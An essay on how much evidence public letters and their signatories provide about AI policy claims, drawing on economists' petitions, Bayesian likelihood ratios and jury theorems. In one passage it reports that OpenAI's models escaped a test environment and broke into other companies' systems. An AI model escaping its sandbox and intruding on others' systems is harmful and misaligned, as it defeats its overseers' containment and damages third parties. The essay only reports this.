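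This record is a reason to listen when people at the leading companies say that AI may soon automate most AI research, but it doesn't make them reliable about policy. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a much-admired set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo was largely right about the technology, including chatbots that reason in writing and then develop into agents. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, including his predictions of a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. Nardo finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*. Its technology forecasts have held up fairly well so far, but in the scenario China centralises its AI labs by mid-2026, and the Chinese companies still compete with one another.

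Nardo suggests that capabilities have been easier to predict because they follow steady trends, which forecasters could extend if they were willing to take the results seriously. Forecasters have no such trend for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate. A few examples from well-known scenarios are a reason not to assume that people who predict capabilities well will also predict politics well, though they don't prove that AI experts are bad at politics in general.

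Forecasts of policy effects are also harder to score than forecasts of test results. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that a conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a certain event occurs, which may differ from the event's effect on that outcome. If governments agree to pause AI, they will probably do so after a frightening accident. A good forecaster might therefore expect more danger in a world with a pause than in one without, even if the pause itself makes people safer. Checking a causal forecast would require seeing the same world with and without the pause. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

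### Two letters from economists

Economists have been signing predictions about policy for much longer than AI researchers have, and two of their letters are old enough to compare with what happened. In May 1930, 1,028 American economists asked President Herbert Hoover to veto the Smoot-Hawley tariff, a bill that raised duties on hundreds of imported goods. They predicted that it would raise consumer prices, hurt exporters and most farmers, provoke other countries to retaliate, and do nothing to reduce unemployment. Hoover signed the bill in June.

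The economists were right about retaliation. Canada raised duties on American goods before Hoover had signed the tariff bill. In *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (2022), the economic historians Kris Mitchener, Kevin O'Rourke and Kirsten Wandschneider estimated that American exports to retaliating countries fell by around 30%. The prediction about prices is harder to assess. The economists meant that prices would be higher than they would have been without the tariff, which nobody could observe directly. Consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but this was during the Great Depression.

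The 1,028 signatories did not predict the Depression, though people sometimes credit them with having foreseen it. Most economic historians consider the tariff a minor cause of it. American imports fell by about 40% in the two years after the bill passed, but Douglas Irwin calculated in *The Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (1998) that higher effective tariffs accounted for less than a quarter of the fall. The letter was a good forecast of the direction of several effects but would have been a poor guide to their size.

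Economists still argue about the 1981 letter against Margaret Thatcher's economic policies. In March of that year, her government raised taxes by about £4 billion during a deep recession, hoping to bring down inflation and interest rates. Two Cambridge professors, Frank Hahn and Robert Neild, collected the signatures of 364 economists at British universities, including Mervyn King, a future governor of the Bank of England. The signatories said there was no basis in economic theory for the government's belief that squeezing demand would permanently control inflation and so bring about an automatic recovery. They predicted that its policies would "deepen the depression", erode British industry and threaten social stability.

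Output began to recover almost as soon as the letter appeared, and inflation fell below 5% by 1983. Critics have mocked the 364 ever since. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, marked the letter's 25th anniversary with a book called *Were 364 Economists All Wrong?* (2006), in which several contributors argued that they were. But unemployment kept rising, passed three million and stayed very high until the second half of the decade. The letter's defenders argue that the recovery doesn't show that the budget worked, because the pound fell sharply in 1981, which helped exporters. Stephen Nickell, who had signed the letter and later helped to set British interest rates, still argued in the anniversary book that the budget had been too harsh.

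The prediction of a deeper depression was wrong if it meant that output would keep falling. If it meant that the budget would make the slump worse than it would otherwise have been, the question is still open after more than forty years. The economists of 1930 relied on the theory of trade, one of the best-established parts of their subject, while those of 1981 were taking sides on the causes of inflation, which divided their profession. Both groups were writing about their own field and about policies with many precedents. Signatories who make claims about an AI pause have neither advantage, and if a pause ever happened, they might still be arguing about its effects decades later.

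### When does a motive matter?

One can easily find a motive for almost any opinion about AI, but a motive weakens someone's testimony only if it raises their chance of making a claim when it is false relative to their chance of making it when it is true. Take again the researcher who has a 60% chance of signing if a claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. If they hate publicity and sign only half as often in either case, the chances are 30% and 10%. The ratio is still 3, so the signature is as informative as before.

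Now suppose the researcher's employer profits when people believe the claim, and that this raises the chances of signing to 80% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The ratio falls to 1.33, and a reader who began at even odds should end at 57%. If the researcher could instead lose their job for signing, the chances might drop to 30% and 3%. Such signatures would be rare, but each would have a ratio of 10 and move the same reader to 91%.

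This is why statements against interest are persuasive. American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but if the original speaker can't testify, they admit remarks so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. Economists similarly distinguish costly signals from cheap talk, which the speaker loses nothing by saying. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, but less so the further apart the interests of speaker and listener are. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains that a costly signal works only if it is harder to send for people who are bluffing than for people who aren't.

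Even the greatest personal sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and announced his resignation in a thread with more than 173 million views, which set off weeks of news coverage about the dangers of AI. Giving up a job at a leading AI company is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of what Coxon believes, but it doesn't make him any better at predicting what a particular policy would do.

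### Did AI staff sign against their own interests?

*Pacing the Frontier* looks like a statement against interest. Its signatories want someone to be able to slow the industry they work in, and many of them own shares in it. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to".

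But the signatories gave up very little, since the statement required nothing of any company. The risk of signing also depended on the employer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with their chief executive. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed although Meta's chief executive objected. People probably do that only if they care about the issue, so Zhao's signature is stronger evidence of sincere worry than a typical one from Anthropic. Signing rates by company partly reflect these differences in risk. The 267 people who withheld their names on the first day may also have feared repercussions, but anonymity protected them from most of these.

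A coordinated slowdown would not necessarily hurt the leading companies either. Each of them spends enormous sums because the others do. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, but if all of them slowed down together, they could save some of that money and keep their lead, much as the members of a cartel gain by agreeing to produce less. So a leading company that endorses a coordinated slowdown gives up less than it first appears to, and may even benefit.

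A company's warning about AI can also advertise its products. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. That figure alarms people who worry about automated research, but it also makes Claude attractive to people who want to buy a coding tool. In July, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. This disclosure was much less flattering, but it was not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face, one of the victims, had found the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, and had already reported it to the police.

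### Money on both sides

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks the executives' proposals serve the executives. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to an essay by Amodei that called for pacing the frontier, he writes that Anthropic asks for sensible, targeted regulations, "all of which happen to create a comparative advantage for Anthropic". Amodei proposed that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, should monitor Anthropic independently, and compared this with banking supervision. Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. He thinks METR's role would be closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also observes that Amodei's concern about AI has not been enough to delay Anthropic's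 stock market flotation.

This is a good reason to give Amodei's endorsement of a particular rule little weight, just as Nvidia's signature is poor evidence that open models are safe. It isn't evidence that the rules are bad, which depends on their details, or that the danger isn't real. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make serious harms worse, and he wants to slow AI development by holding companies liable for the damage their products cause and strictly enforcing the penalties. The mathematicians' letter also partly answers the charge that every warning is company propaganda, because its signatories had no significant involvement with AI companies and based their conclusion about speed on their own subject.

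Opponents of regulation go further than Karpf. After Coxon's resignation, many Twitter accounts began to describe warnings about AI as a paid campaign to advance left-wing causes or entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston collected more than 10,000 of their posts with the help of AI tools and traced who was spreading the message. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that much of it came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the AI industry, its political organisations and the White House. These accounts included those of Leading the Future, an industry-affiliated advocacy group, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this political work. Nine lines of attack surged immediately after the resignation.

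Johnston also takes a side in this dispute, since his organisation campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He found several prominent critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who regard fears about AI as industry hype. Because he searched for accounts that promoted one message, his data can show that industry figures amplified it, but not what share of all sceptics have links to the industry. Many people reacting to the same news without coordinating would also produce a sudden surge.

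Suppose he is right about the funding. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and would probably oppose strict regulation whether or not a pause would work, so its opposition is little evidence about what a pause would do. The same goes for a campaign group whose donors have already decided that AI must slow down. Learning who paid for a message can reduce its likelihood ratio to 1, which means the message is no evidence either way. The ratio would fall below 1, making the message evidence against its own claim, only if the sponsors were more likely to pay for it when the claim was false.

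## What can be inferred from the people who did not sign?

A headline about a public letter gives the number of people who signed it. To interpret that number, a reader also needs to know the size of the eligible pool, meaning everyone who could have signed. A thousand signatures from a pool of 1,100 people would show near-unanimity, while a thousand from a million could come from a small fringe. Hardly any letters give the size of their pool.

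In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. This was a rare case in which most of the group signed, so readers didn't have to guess what a silent majority thought. Even so, the letter showed what the staff were willing to demand more clearly than what they believed about the board's reasons. Many of them stood to make money from a share sale that the dismissal had put in doubt, and anyone who refused to sign would have been easy to notice.

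Most letters about AI are signed by a small fraction of a large, ill-defined pool of potential signatories, and whether someone in that pool signs depends on several things besides their opinion.

### How a list gets its names

Organisers naturally ask people they expect to agree. *Pacing the Frontier* had help from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Decoder. Mowshowitz noticed that the signature drive seemed to have focused on senior people, since a much larger share of the famous names had signed than of the staff as a whole. Organisers can also filter the names after signing. The team behind the 2023 extinction statement published only names above a certain bar, because it thought this would give the statement more authority. Such a list will look more eminent than the whole group of people who agree with the statement.

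People who feel strongly about an issue are more likely to sign a letter about it, while those who think it is complicated have no letter that states their view. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed a warning about AI and jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) sets it beside a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists from the month before, in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Sixteen people are a tiny sample, and an economist who expects no net change could still want governments to prepare for upheaval. But nobody organises a letter to say that there will probably be no net change, so readers who follow only letters would hardly know that serious economists hold this view.

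Finally, an organiser who can find only a dozen signatories usually drops the letter, and the public doesn't hear about it. If ten groups each try out a letter on a different claim and only the three that reach a thousand names go public, every letter readers see will have at least a thousand names.

Medicine has the same problem with clinical trials. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the US drug regulator's files. Of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive, 37 had been published. Only 14 of the other 36 had been published, and 11 of those articles made the results look positive. Turner's team could work this out because companies have to register their trials with the regulator, but there is no register of abandoned letters.

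### A thousand experts out of a hundred thousand

A large number of signatures can mean little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 experts are eligible to sign a letter claiming that a six-month pause would lower the risk of catastrophe. If the claim is true, 5% of them would sign, giving about 5,000 signatures. If it is false, 2% would still sign because they are mistaken or have other reasons, giving about 2,000.

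Newspapers report that "more than 1,000 experts" have signed. A total above 1,000 was almost certain whether the claim is true or false. If it is false and people decide independently, the total will usually be within 100 of 2,000 and has practically no chance of falling below 1,000. The likelihood ratio of the headline is therefore about 1, and a reader who gave the claim a 50% chance before reading the headline should still give it 50%.

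Each signature taken alone favours the claim, because an expert is 2.5 times as likely to sign if it is true (5% divided by 2%). Multiplying 2.5 by itself a thousand times would give near certainty, but that calculation leaves out everyone who didn't sign. An expert stays silent 95% of the time if the claim is true and 98% of the time if it is false, so each silence has a likelihood ratio of 95/98, or about 0.97. One silence is almost no evidence, but tens of thousands of them together weigh heavily against the claim.

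In this example, the evidence from experts who signed and the evidence from those who didn't cancel out at about 3,280 signatures. A letter with more signatures than that supports the claim, and one with fewer counts against it. Although 2,000 signatures sounds like a lot, a letter with that many would be overwhelming evidence that the claim is false.

The exact total is useful here only because we know both signing rates, which nobody knows for a real letter. If the organisers had a poor mailing list, perhaps only 2% would have signed if the claim were true and 0.8% if it were false. In that case, 2,000 signatures would be overwhelming evidence that the claim is true. But a reader who thinks the two sets of rates equally likely learns nothing about the claim from a total of 2,000. The likelihood ratio is again 1, because that total is as likely with a true claim and a poor mailing list as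 with a false claim and a good one.

### Signing rates for *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier* has a better-defined pool of potential signatories than most letters, because signatories had to prove that they worked for an AI company. The pause letter of 2023 had no such check at first. Its early list included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who replied that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. The Future of Life Institute had to stop adding names until its vetting caught up. The organisers of the 2026 statement knew who was behind even the pseudonyms. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon told followers that the organisers had replaced the real name on the signature with the pseudonym.

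There were 1,134 people on the list on 28 July, its first day. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The other 18 worked for smaller developers such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, or for companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

Nearly half of the signatories worked for Anthropic, which is much smaller than Google or Meta. Andrew Trask calculated each company's signing rate using the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reports Trask's results as 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, including its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The combined rate for all three companies was 4%.

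The rates depend heavily on who counts as an employee. Trask found 10,473 people at OpenAI, but Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, updated twelve days before the statement appeared, puts the number at roughly 4,500. That figure may have been out of date, since Fortune (2026) had reported the same number in March, along with a plan to grow to about 8,000. LinkedIn counts are probably too high, because contractors and former employees can still be listed there as employees. The estimates for Anthropic nearly agree. TipRanks, a site for investors, reported 5,051 employees on 22 June, with the number growing by more than 4% in a week, and Trask found 5,567 five weeks later.

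| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Possible size of the pool | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,051 to 5,567 | 9.6% to 10.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 to 10,473 | 3.2% to 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Trask's count) to about 190,000 (all of Google's parent company) | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | About 79,000 (whole company, end of 2025) | 0.08% |

On all of these figures, Anthropic's employees were the most likely to sign, but they may have been three times as likely as OpenAI's or only about 30% more likely, depending on which figures are used. The rates for Google and Meta are even harder to interpret, because most of their employees sell advertising, run data centres or work on products that have little to do with frontier AI. Some of these employees also signed, including a security officer from Google's cloud business, a content producer at Meta and an engineer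 from Meta's virtual-reality division. Anthropic's signatories include a recruiter and several people in sales. Calculating the share of AI researchers who signed would require counting the researchers among both the signatories and the staff, but many signatories gave no job title.

The differences between the companies are probably too large to be only an artefact of counting. A real difference of opinion is one plausible reason. Former OpenAI employees who had left partly over disagreements about safety founded Anthropic, which has attracted worried researchers ever since. If people who already feared rapid progress chose to work there, Anthropic's high rate reflects its recruitment rather than anything its staff discovered after they arrived.

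How the statement circulated could have mattered just as much. Suppose half the staff at two companies agree with a statement. At one, a co-founder posts it in a channel everyone reads, and a fifth of those who agree sign. At the other, it passes between friends, and only one in twenty-five of those who agree signs. The signing rates would be 10% and 2%, although opinion at the two companies was identical. The risk of signing also differed between employers.

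Trask calculated that 4% of the overall pool had signed, but the other 96% were not necessarily opponents. He calculated this on the day the statement appeared, and the list grew by another 190 names in the next five days. Some employees hadn't heard of it yet or hadn't got round to signing, and others may have been waiting to see who else would sign.

### When is silence informative?

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom described a situation in which silence reveals almost everything. A seller knows how good a product is and can prove it, but may choose to say nothing.

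Imagine that used cars have quality scores from 1 to 10, and that every owner has a certificate showing the score. The owner of a car that scores 10 will show the certificate. Buyers then know that a car offered without a certificate scores 9 at most, and will pay only the average value of the remaining cars. Owners of cars that score 9 would get less than their cars are worth, so they show their certificates too. Owners of cars that score 8 then have the same reason to show theirs, and so on down the scale. Eventually only the owners of the worst cars have nothing to gain by showing a certificate, so buyers can safely assume that a seller who doesn't show one has a bad car.

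Signing a letter rarely meets all the assumptions behind Milgrom's result, so we usually can't use that result to conclude that an expert who doesn't sign disagrees with the letter. The result assumes that the buyer knows the seller holds a certificate, that showing it costs nothing, that nobody can forge it, and that every seller wants buyers to think well of the car.

Some people stay silent out of fear. IPTF, a privacy project for the Ethereum blockchain, gives an extreme example from Venezuela, where opponents of President Hugo Chávez signed a petition for a vote to remove him. In 2004, a member of parliament published the signatories' names and national identity numbers on his website, and public employees on the list lost their jobs. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Venezuela responsible for such dismissals in 2018. *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), by economists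 led by Chang-Tai Hsieh, matched the list with household surveys and found that the earnings of people on it fell by about 5%. Anyone who remembered this would hesitate to sign another petition, whatever they thought of the president.

AI researchers face much milder risks, such as annoying a manager or missing a promotion. Organisers can reduce these risks by letting people sign anonymously. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its organisers verified signatures but let people withhold their names, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Anonymity makes a decision not to sign slightly more informative, because fear is less likely to be the reason. It can't remove fear entirely, because employees still have to trust the organisers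 with proof of employment.

Some people who did not sign are indifferent. Others may agree with the letter but think that letters achieve nothing, or have a rule against signing any. Many never see the letter, especially if they live far from the organisers or speak another language. The absence of their signatures is not evidence about the letter's claim, because they would not have signed whether it was true or false.

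Even well-informed people who don't sign a statement may not oppose it. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is among the prominent signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* that Mowshowitz lists, though both certainly knew about it. But it would be wrong to infer that either opposed it. Altman's company endorsed the statement and helped to write it, and Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, named Hassabis in her comment on the statement's site as one of the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

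Silence is informative when someone knew about the letter, had an opinion on the subject, had little to lose and would normally be expected to sign. For example, an expert might have a 90% chance of signing if a claim were true and a 30% chance if it were false. If that expert doesn't sign, the likelihood ratio is 10/70, or one seventh, and a reader who began at even odds should lower the probability of the claim to 12.5%. The ratio for a random member of the pool of 100,000 is 0.97, so the absence of one close colleague who always signs such letters can outweigh the silence of dozens of strangers.

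Anthropic's absence from the open-weights letter of July 2026 comes close to meeting these conditions. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon had signed, and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic regularly speaks on AI policy and must have known about the letter. Willison recounts that it published its own position three days after the letter's date. The letter defends distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, while Anthropic wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic also warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Anyone who had guessed from its absence that it disagreed with the letter would have been right, but could easily have gone on to guess, wrongly, that it wanted to ban open models. The company stated that it had never advocated a ban. Readers could learn what Anthropic disagreed with only from its own explanation.

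The absence of a whole company is harder to explain by opinion alone. Mowshowitz called xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, the only company conspicuously missing from *Pacing the Frontier*. The request was modest enough that more than a thousand employees of xAI's competitors signed it, so it would be surprising if none of xAI's engineers agreed with it. Either few of them saw the statement or they had some reason not to sign in public.

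### Long lists on both sides

A long list of signatures is not strong evidence for a claim. Opposite claims regularly attract long lists, because a large pool of potential signatories contains enough people to fill both.

In 2001, the Discovery Institute, an American think tank that promotes intelligent design, began collecting scientists' signatures for *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism*. The statement expresses scepticism that random mutation and natural selection can account for the complexity of life, and adds that "careful examination of the evidence for Darwinian theory should be encouraged". More than 1,000 people with doctorates had signed it by 2019.

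The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, replied in 2003 with Project Steve, named in honour of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Its statement calls evolution a well-supported principle of biology, and only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, may sign it. More than 1,400 have signed. Since only about 1% of scientists have such a name, the Center estimates that each Steve represents about a hundred scientists, so an equally energetic campaign open to all scientists might have collected 140,000 signatures.

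Project Steve corrects for the size of the pool in a way that anyone can follow. Scientists who share one first name produced a longer list than the thousand doubters, so the doubters are weaker evidence of a serious split among scientists. The project is not a survey, though, and the Steves who signed may have been unusually keen on the joke. The wording of the *Dissent* also helped it gain signatures, because a biologist who accepts evolution could agree that scientists should examine the evidence carefully.

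The Oregon Petition has a much longer list of signatories. The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, first circulated it in 1998 to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The petition denies that there is convincing evidence that these gases will cause "catastrophic heating of the Earth's atmosphere". It has 31,487 American signatories, about as many as the pause letter has in total, and 9,029 of them have doctorates.

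However, anyone in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree in a suitable scientific subject could sign, and American universities have awarded more than 10 million science degrees since 1970. Only about 0.3% of those eligible therefore signed. The organisers counted 39 climatologists among the signatories. These figures are compatible with the finding that more than 90% of climate scientists believe human activity is causing climate change.

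In 2001, *Scientific American* checked a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in subjects related to climate. It could identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it and three couldn't remember it. One had died and five didn't reply. So even the people on a list may not hold the opinion they signed, and the error grows as the list gets older.

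Nearly all specialists are on one side about evolution and climate change. Specialists were more divided over COVID-19 in October 2020. Three epidemiologists and health economists, Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff, published the *Great Barrington Declaration*, which argued that governments should protect vulnerable people and let everyone else return to normal life. Ten days later, a group of researchers replied in the medical journal the *Lancet* with the *John Snow Memorandum*, which called this strategy a dangerous fallacy and argued for restrictions until infections were low. Thousands of scientists and doctors signed each document. The *Declaration* was also open to the public and gathered several hundred thousand other names, including fake ones such as "Dr Johnny Bananas".

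In *Citation Impact and Social Media Visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow Signatories* (2022), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis checked how many signatories were among the most cited scientists in their field. Of the original key signatories, 21 of 47 (45%) for the *Declaration* and 15 of 34 (44%) for the *Memorandum* were. In random samples of 30 scientists from each of the longer lists, he found five who were highly cited for the *Declaration* and three for the *Memorandum*.

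All 34 key signatories of the *Memorandum* had personal Twitter accounts, but only 19 of the 47 key signatories of the *Declaration* did. By November 2021, 13 of the *Memorandum*'s key signatories and four of the *Declaration*'s had more than 50,000 followers. Ioannidis suggested that this difference might have created the impression that the *Memorandum* represented the dominant scientific view.

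Critics of Ioannidis objected to his measurements and his conclusion. He had used the Kardashian index, which compares a scientist's Twitter following with their citations, but the biologist Neil Hall had proposed it in 2014 as satire. The surgeon David Gorski, who writes for the blog Science-Based Medicine, regarded the study as an attack on the *Declaration*'s opponents. Ioannidis had argued against long lockdowns and had written a well-known study with Bhattacharya. Counting Twitter followers also ignores other kinds of influence, such as the access that the *Declaration*'s writers had to the White House. And a highly cited scientist in a field far from epidemics may know little about how to control one. The key signatories came from 30 fields, only nine of which were represented on both sides.

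These objections weaken Ioannidis's explanation of why one view prevailed, but not his finding that eminent scientists had signed both documents. That finding doesn't show how epidemiologists as a whole were divided. Even if 95% of them had favoured one document and 5% the other, each could still have had a few dozen eminent signatories.

The two AI letters of July 2026 also drew long lists of signatories. At the start of August, Willison put the totals at 235 companies for the open-weights letter and 1,324 employees for *Pacing the Frontier*. These totals don't show which letter had more support, because one counts companies and the other counts people. Many thousands of companies use open models and could have signed the first letter, and tens of thousands of people could have signed the second, so both lists would probably have been long even if opinion in the industry had been quite different.

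### Ideology and economists' petitions

When a profession has produced many letters, we can compare who signed which. *Economist Petitions: Ideology Revealed* (2010), by David Hedengren, Daniel Klein and Carrie Milton, does this for economists, using a database of the signatories to 35 petitions from 1994 to 2009 on subjects such as taxes, trade and the minimum wage. It classifies the petitions by whether they would increase or reduce individual liberty, in the sense of freedom from government interference. If economists judged each question purely on the evidence, and the evidence favoured intervention in some cases and markets in others, many should have signed petitions of both kinds.

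Economists who signed petitions for less government interference rarely signed any for more, and vice versa. A person's earlier signatures were therefore a good guide to which side they would support next, even on a completely different subject.

Klein is a libertarian economist who edits the journal that published the study, and someone with other politics might have classified some of the petitions differently. The pattern may also have innocent causes. Economists who believe markets usually work well will apply that belief to many subjects, and may have good evidence for it. Organisers also tend to write to the people who signed their previous petition, so economists on the other side may never have received an invitation. The study covers only economists who sign petitions, who are probably more ideological than the many who sign none.

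How much a signature should count as evidence depends on the signer's usual views. Suppose an economist who dislikes regulation has a 50% chance of signing a petition against a new rule if the rule is harmful and a 45% chance if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio of that signature is only about 1.1. A colleague who usually supports regulation might have a 6% chance of signing if the rule is harmful and a 1% chance if it is harmless, a ratio of 6. The petition will contain many more signatures from opponents of regulation, but each signature from a supporter is stronger evidence that the rule is harmful. Two petitions with the same number of signatures can therefore differ greatly as evidence, depending on how many people signed against their usual inclination.

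Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fit this description. Vie McCoy of OpenAI assured followers who want AI to advance as fast as possible that McCoy was not in favour of stopping. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, McCoy called the statement the first letter of its sort to be "meaningfully reasonable". McCoy's signature is better evidence that the statement's worry is well founded than another signature from someone who has endorsed every warning about AI since 2023. The milder request also contributed to McCoy's decision to sign, since McCoy had not found the earlier letters reasonable.

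## How many independent opinions does a list of a thousand names contain?

If a thousand people each work out an answer separately and all reach the same one, they are very unlikely to be wrong. But if 999 of them copied the answer from one person, the group is only as reliable as that person. Most public letters fall somewhere between these two cases.

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, which is about a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that members' errors are unrelated to each other. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to choose correctly, and the majority of a big enough group is almost certain to be right.

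Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time, and exactly two of them are right another 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority of 101 such people is right about 98% of the time.

Whether a group's majority is more reliable than its members depends on how competent they are. If 101 people are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time, and a larger group would be wrong even more often. Nobody has had feedback on the effects of an AI pause, so we can't be sure that signatories judge them better than a coin toss would. Unequal competence can also make a majority less reliable than its best member. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time.

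A letter also differs from a vote because it lists only the people who said yes. But Condorcet's assumption of independence still matters for letters, because a reader who treats every signature as separate evidence is making the same assumption.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

People can agree without copying each other. Two experts who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and whose errors are unrelated, will agree 68% of the time, because they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 divided by 68). If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second expert's opinion adds no information.

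A second opinion loses value when it tends to be wrong on the same occasions as the first, not merely because the two agree. Two opinions are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, one person's error gives no information about the other's.

People who have never met can still hold opinions that aren't independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent as long as the voters don't influence each other. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, so if the main witness lies convincingly, most jurors will be wrong together. A shared method or way of thinking can have the same effect.

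The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann revised the jury theorem to allow for such common causes. Once we know whether the witness lied, the jurors' remaining errors may be independent. But we can no longer assume that each juror is right more than half the time, because a good liar fools most of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assumed only that the shared evidence is at least as likely to help people as to mislead them by the same amount. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but the chance that the majority is right levels off below certainty, at the chance that the evidence points the right way plus half the chance that it points neither way.

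Suppose the shared evidence is helpful in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%, and each person is right 60% of the time when it is helpful and 40% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, one person is then right 56% of the time and the majority of 101 people about 79% of the time, and even a much larger crowd can't get above 80%.

More names can overcome this limit only if each new person brings new evidence, as when several chemists each run their own test on the same liquid. Few people gather their own evidence before they sign a letter.

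### The effective number of opinions

The decision analysts Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on the precision and value of such a set "tend to be remarkably low".

The formula associated with their paper covers the simplest case, in which several experts estimate a number, their errors are equally large on average, and each pair of errors has the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means everyone makes the same error.

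Call the variance of one expert's error s². If n experts have unrelated errors, the average of their estimates has an error variance of s²/n, so it becomes very accurate as n grows. If the errors are correlated, each pair of experts adds to the variance, which becomes

s²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

We want to know how many independent experts, k, would give an equally accurate average. The variance of their average is s²/k, and setting the two variances equal gives

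k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of opinions. As more experts join, k approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

The limit exists because averaging removes only some kinds of error. If a thousand people weigh a parcel on the same faulty scales, some will read the dial a little high and others a little low. Averaging cancels out these misreadings but not the fault in the scales, which affects every reading in the same way. The subtitle of *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) calls Clemen and Winkler's result surprising, which suggests that even specialists didn't expect the effect to be so large.

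*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan. The table compares an intermediate total, 1,171, with a list of 100 names and with the 31,810 signatures on the pause letter.

| Correlation between errors | 100 names | 1,171 names | 31,810 names | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,171 | 31,810 | None |
| 0.01 | 50 | 92 | 99.7 | 100 |
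| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, makes 1,171 opinions worth only about 92 independent ones. At 0.1 they are worth about 10, and at 0.3 only 3.3. Extra names hardly help once a list is long. At a correlation of 0.1, the pause letter's 31,810 signatures add less than one independent opinion to what the first hundred provide. An organiser who wants stronger evidence would do better to find signatories who think differently from one another.

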